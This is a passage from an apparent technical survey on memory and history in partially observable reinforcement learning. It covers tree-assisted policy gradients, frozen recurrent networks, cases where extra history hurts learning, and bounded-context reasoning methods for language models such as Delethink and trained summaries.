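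The best evaluation overstates a noisy method's performance. If evaluations vary independently around a fixed average, the best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above it. ASMPG's scores fluctuated strongly, especially in the two navigation tasks, as expected from its high-variance gradient estimates. The average learning curves do not have this bias, so they are better evidence for ASMPG.

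Kar and colleagues gave the baselines as many memory dimensions as ASMPG had labels. With eight labels, ASMPG's memory holds three bits, while eight real numbers can hold far more, so ASMPG did better with less capacity. However, the baselines ran with their standard hyperparameters, which may not suit such small memories.

Both baselines also belong to the same family. The test did not include a recurrent network trained for reward or a policy with stacked observations, so it cannot show whether ASMPG's advantage comes from its particular kind of memory or would appear with any memory trained for reward.

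### Adding a tree of histories

Policy gradients can also get stuck at poor policies, as in the two-choice game where the agent learned to choose A twice. Morimura, Ota and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this in *Policy Gradient Algorithms with Monte Carlo Tree Learning for Non-Markov Decision Processes* by adapting Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that the game-playing program AlphaZero uses.

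The tree branches with each action and observation, so every history has its own place in it. For each history $h$ and action $a$ in the tree, the algorithm stores the number of tries $m(h,a)$ and the average return $q(h,a)$. The standard rule picks the action with the highest value of

$$q(h,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log\sum_b m(h,b)}{m(h,a)}}.$$

The second term is large for actions the agent has rarely tried, so the agent returns to them even if their first results were poor. Ordinary tree search needs a simulator to try out actions before each move. Morimura and colleagues instead build one tree from the agent's real episodes.

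At each step, the agent follows the tree's policy $\pi_{\text{tree}}$ with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise the policy $\pi_\theta$ that the gradient trains. Since $\pi_\theta$ did not choose every action, the algorithm multiplies each score by

$$\frac{(1-\lambda)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid h)}{(1-\lambda)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid h) + \lambda\,\pi_{\text{tree}}(a \mid h)}.$$

For example, if $\lambda = 0.5$ and an action has probability 0.1 under $\pi_\theta$ and 0.9 under the tree, its score gets a weight of only 0.1. Morimura and colleagues prove that the gradient of the combined policy's return then converges to zero in history-dependent problems. The proof requires the tree to learn on a faster schedule than $\pi_\theta$ and to choose actions with softmax probabilities. As with ordinary gradient ascent, the limit need not be the best policy.

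The first of two experiments, each with ten runs, used randomly generated problems with about $10^{25}$ possible histories, in which part of the reward depended on the whole history. REINFORCE learned fastest but often got stuck. The tree alone kept improving, but slowly, because it shares no information between histories that differ even slightly. The combination of the two learned quickly and kept improving, but a version without the correction to the scores did poorly.

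The second experiment used a T-maze, with a recurrent network as $\pi_\theta$. The harder version had a corridor of length 100, with the agent starting in the middle. PPO did about as well as REINFORCE, and combining the two clearly outperformed either alone. Learning $\lambda$ during training helped further in the T-maze but not in the random problems.

The tree is most useful when the same histories recur. With noisy sensors, almost every history would be new after the first few steps of an episode, so the tree could guide the agent only during those steps. The tree also needs more storage as the agent encounters more histories.

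### Recurrence, transformers and stacking

Earlier comparisons found no single kind of memory that was always best. As Huang and colleagues report, Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone found in 2015 that recurrent networks had no systematic advantage over a finite window on Atari-style games. In 2022, Tianwei Ni and colleagues found that carefully tuned recurrent networks were a strong baseline for many POMDPs. On POPGym, a set of memory tasks released in 2023, a recurrent network did best, but simple stacking was competitive.

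How much it helps to stack observations depends on the task and the training method. Two earlier observations were enough to balance CartPole with its velocities hidden, but stacking 32 readings hardly helped PPO in Gözel's linear system.

*RLBenchNet* (2025) describes recurrent networks as robust for short-term memory and transformers as strongest in complex tasks with long horizons. But the computation a transformer needs grows with the square of the sequence length. State-space models such as Mamba are a compromise, since they update a fixed-size memory at each step.

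In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) tested whether a network's recurrent units need training. They gave these units random weights, froze them, and trained only the other layers, which reduced the number of trained parameters by 47% to 70%.

The experiments used two kinds of network. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) has gates that control how much of the memory each observation replaces. A linear recurrent unit (LRU) multiplies each component of its memory by a fixed factor and adds the new input. Higher scores in the table are better, but scores are comparable only within a row.

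| Benchmark | Trained LRU | Frozen LRU | Trained GRU | Frozen GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPGym, 18 settings | 0.458 | 0.464 | 0.435 | 0.386 |
| Simulated robots, 7 settings | 831.9 | 791.8 | 842.8 | 772.9 |
| POPGym Arcade, 4 games seen as images | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |

In the robot tasks, where sensors showed only positions or only velocities, freezing reduced the average score by 5% for the LRU and 8% for the GRU. The frozen LRU's lead in the arcade games is based on only five runs per game.

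In another test, the agent had to recall one bit after a delay. The trained LRU always succeeded at delays of up to 512 steps, the frozen LRU at up to 256, and both GRUs at up to 128.

The LRU's design explains how random weights can be enough. A component that keeps 90% of its value per step retains about $2 \times 10^{-12}$ of a signal after 256 steps, but one that keeps 99% retains 7.6%. If the random network includes some slowly fading components, the trained layers only have to extract the signal from them.

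The success of random weights probably depends on a large memory. Wang and colleagues' networks had hundreds of units, so some could keep a useful signal by chance. An agent with only three labels has to learn which distinctions to keep. Random weights also do not suit every task. Wang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents with frozen networks failed at several counting tasks. Their own experiments did not include transformers or stacking.

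### When more history hurts

More history can make a trained policy worse, even though the best possible policy with more information is never worse than the best with less. Robots that learn by imitating an expert's recorded actions are especially vulnerable. Suppose a human driver repeats the previous action, accelerating or braking, on 95% of steps. A policy that sees the previous action can match 95% of the recorded actions by copying it, so it scores higher on the recordings than a policy that sees only the camera image and matches 90%. But on the road, the copying policy keeps repeating its own last action, so a car that starts by accelerating never brakes. Testing the policy in the car would reveal the problem, as would training it on rewards from its own driving.

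Extra history can also hurt an agent that does learn from rewards. Yuan and Xie (2026) found this in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, using language models that solve puzzles one move at a time. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and in Futoshiki, the player fills a grid with numbers that satisfy inequality signs. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which a four-billion-parameter model solved the puzzle.

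| What the model sees | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting board and past moves | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| All boards and moves so far | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |

All three inputs contain enough information, because the starting board and the moves determine the current board. The current board is a Markov state, so earlier boards cannot improve the best possible policy. Yet adding them lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons, across two models, three puzzles and two levels of difficulty.

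Models seem to do worse from past moves than from the current board mostly because they learn from a single reward at the end. When Yuan and Xie instead gave the model the exact advantage of every move, it solved 54.8% of Futoshiki puzzles from past moves and 64.8% from the current board. These runs also skipped an initial phase of supervised training, so they do not perfectly isolate the effect of this change.

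Yuan and Xie did not let the models reason before each move, because a model that reasons often works out future boards. The gap might therefore be smaller for a model that can reason. The models got the current board from the puzzle itself during training but from a separate prediction model during testing. If the prediction model is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ per move, their bound on the loss over $H$ moves includes a term of $2H^3\varepsilon$. With 20 moves and an error rate of 0.1%, this term is 16, while the highest possible return under the theorem's assumptions is 20.

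### Language models that reason with a bounded state

A language model's *context* is the text it can use to produce the next token, which is a word or part of a word. While the model reasons without outside input, each new context is the old one plus a token, so generation is Markov in the context. If the context contains the whole interaction, it is also the model's full history.

When a language model interacts with users and tools, its observation at each step may not be a Markov state. A user's reply may depend on an unstated goal, and a program's output may depend on a file that someone else has changed. The complete transcript is still a Markov state, because any full history is one, but a transcript with old messages removed may not be.

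Keeping the full context is expensive for a transformer. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, therefore train a model to reason with a context of bounded length. Their method, Delethink, works as follows:

1. The model reasons for up to 8,000 tokens.
2. The program deletes all the reasoning except the first 100 tokens and the last 4,000. The question also stays.
3. The model continues for up to 4,000 more tokens, and the program repeats the deletion until the model finishes or reaches its budget.

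With four continuations, the budget is $8{,}000 + 4 \times 4{,}000 = 24{,}000$ tokens. The model earns a reward only for a correct final answer, so it has to learn to write down what it will need before the program deletes the rest.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Delethink did at least as well in three mathematics competitions as the same model trained with a full 24,000-token context. When Aghajohari and colleagues raised the limit to 128,000 tokens without more training, the Delethink model kept improving, while the full-context model stopped improving at about its training length. After 150 more training steps with a limit of 96,000 tokens, the Delethink model solved 49% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, using 36,000 tokens on average.

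Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with an average of 96,000 tokens would take 7 months on one H100 chip with Delethink and 27 months with the full context. Below about 32,000 tokens, Delethink can take more computation than the full context, partly because it processes the retained tokens twice.

Some larger models can reason this way without special training. With chunks of 16,000 tokens, a 120-billion-parameter model nearly matched its full-context scores in mathematics. Crosswords were harder because Delethink can delete words the model has already found. The model's scores were similar to those with the full context on 7-by-7 puzzles but lower on 14-by-14 ones.

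### Summaries instead of a window

Delethink keeps the newest text whatever it contains, whereas a summary can keep an important fact from any point in the reasoning. *ReSum* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to summarize their own reasoning periodically, and *InftyThink+* (2026) also trains models to reason in a bounded context.

*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, 2026) trains a separate model to write the summaries. Whenever the working text reaches 4,096 tokens, this model replaces all but the last 128 tokens with a summary of up to 512 tokens. Its reward depends on whether the reasoning model assigns similar probabilities to the same continuations when given the summary as when given the full text. This resembles the second condition for an information state, which concerns predicting what comes next. Training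 needs no correct answers and does not change the reasoning model.

Cao and Xie first tested shorter contexts on lists of 64 separate multiplication problems. With its full context, the reasoning model answered 46.9% of the problems correctly overall, but fewer than 5% of the last ones. Keeping only the question and the last 256 tokens raised overall accuracy to 74.0%, and trained summaries raised it to 82.2%. The full context contained everything that the shorter ones did, so the model did worse with it because it handled long contexts badly.

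The next table gives the percentage of correct answers from a reasoning model with four billion parameters and a budget of 32,000 tokens. AIME, BeyondAIME and HMMT are sets of competition problems, and Zebra is a logic puzzle. With Reasoning Cache, the model makes repeated attempts of 16,000 tokens and writes notes of up to 2,048 tokens after each.

| Task | Full context | Delethink | Reasoning Cache | Untrained summaries | Trained summaries |
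|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 53.4 | 58.6 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 61.1 |
| BeyondAIME | 31.8 | 34.9 | 36.8 | 35.2 | 36.6 |
| HMMT 2025 | 29.9 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 34.1 | 35.7 |
| Zebra | 48.1 | 52.2 | 53.8 | 51.5 | 54.6 |
| Sokoban | 37.5 | 35.7 | 39.9 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| Futoshiki | 45.2 | 45.9 | 42.4 | 34.2 | 46.1 |

In mathematics, shortening the context in any of these ways helped, and training the summaries added less than 2 points. In the puzzles, training added 3 to 12 points. Delethink did worse than the full context on Sokoban because it often deleted the locations of the targets and the meaning of the coordinates.

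Cao and Xie's comparison uses Delethink's deletion rule without the reinforcement learning that Aghajohari and colleagues added, and it omits summaries trained on correct answers. The results therefore do not show whether a language model's memory should be trained on rewards or on predictions.

At a budget of 128,000 tokens, trained summaries scored 8.0 points higher than the full context across the three mathematics sets, but no higher than untrained summaries. Cao and Xie suggest that the extra tokens let the model rederive what a poor summary had left out. Reasoning Cache scored highest in mathematics at this budget, 4.2 points above trained summaries. Part of its advantage comes from continuing after it has an answer. It scored 52.2% with all eight attempts, but 42.9% when it stopped at the first attempt that ended on its own.
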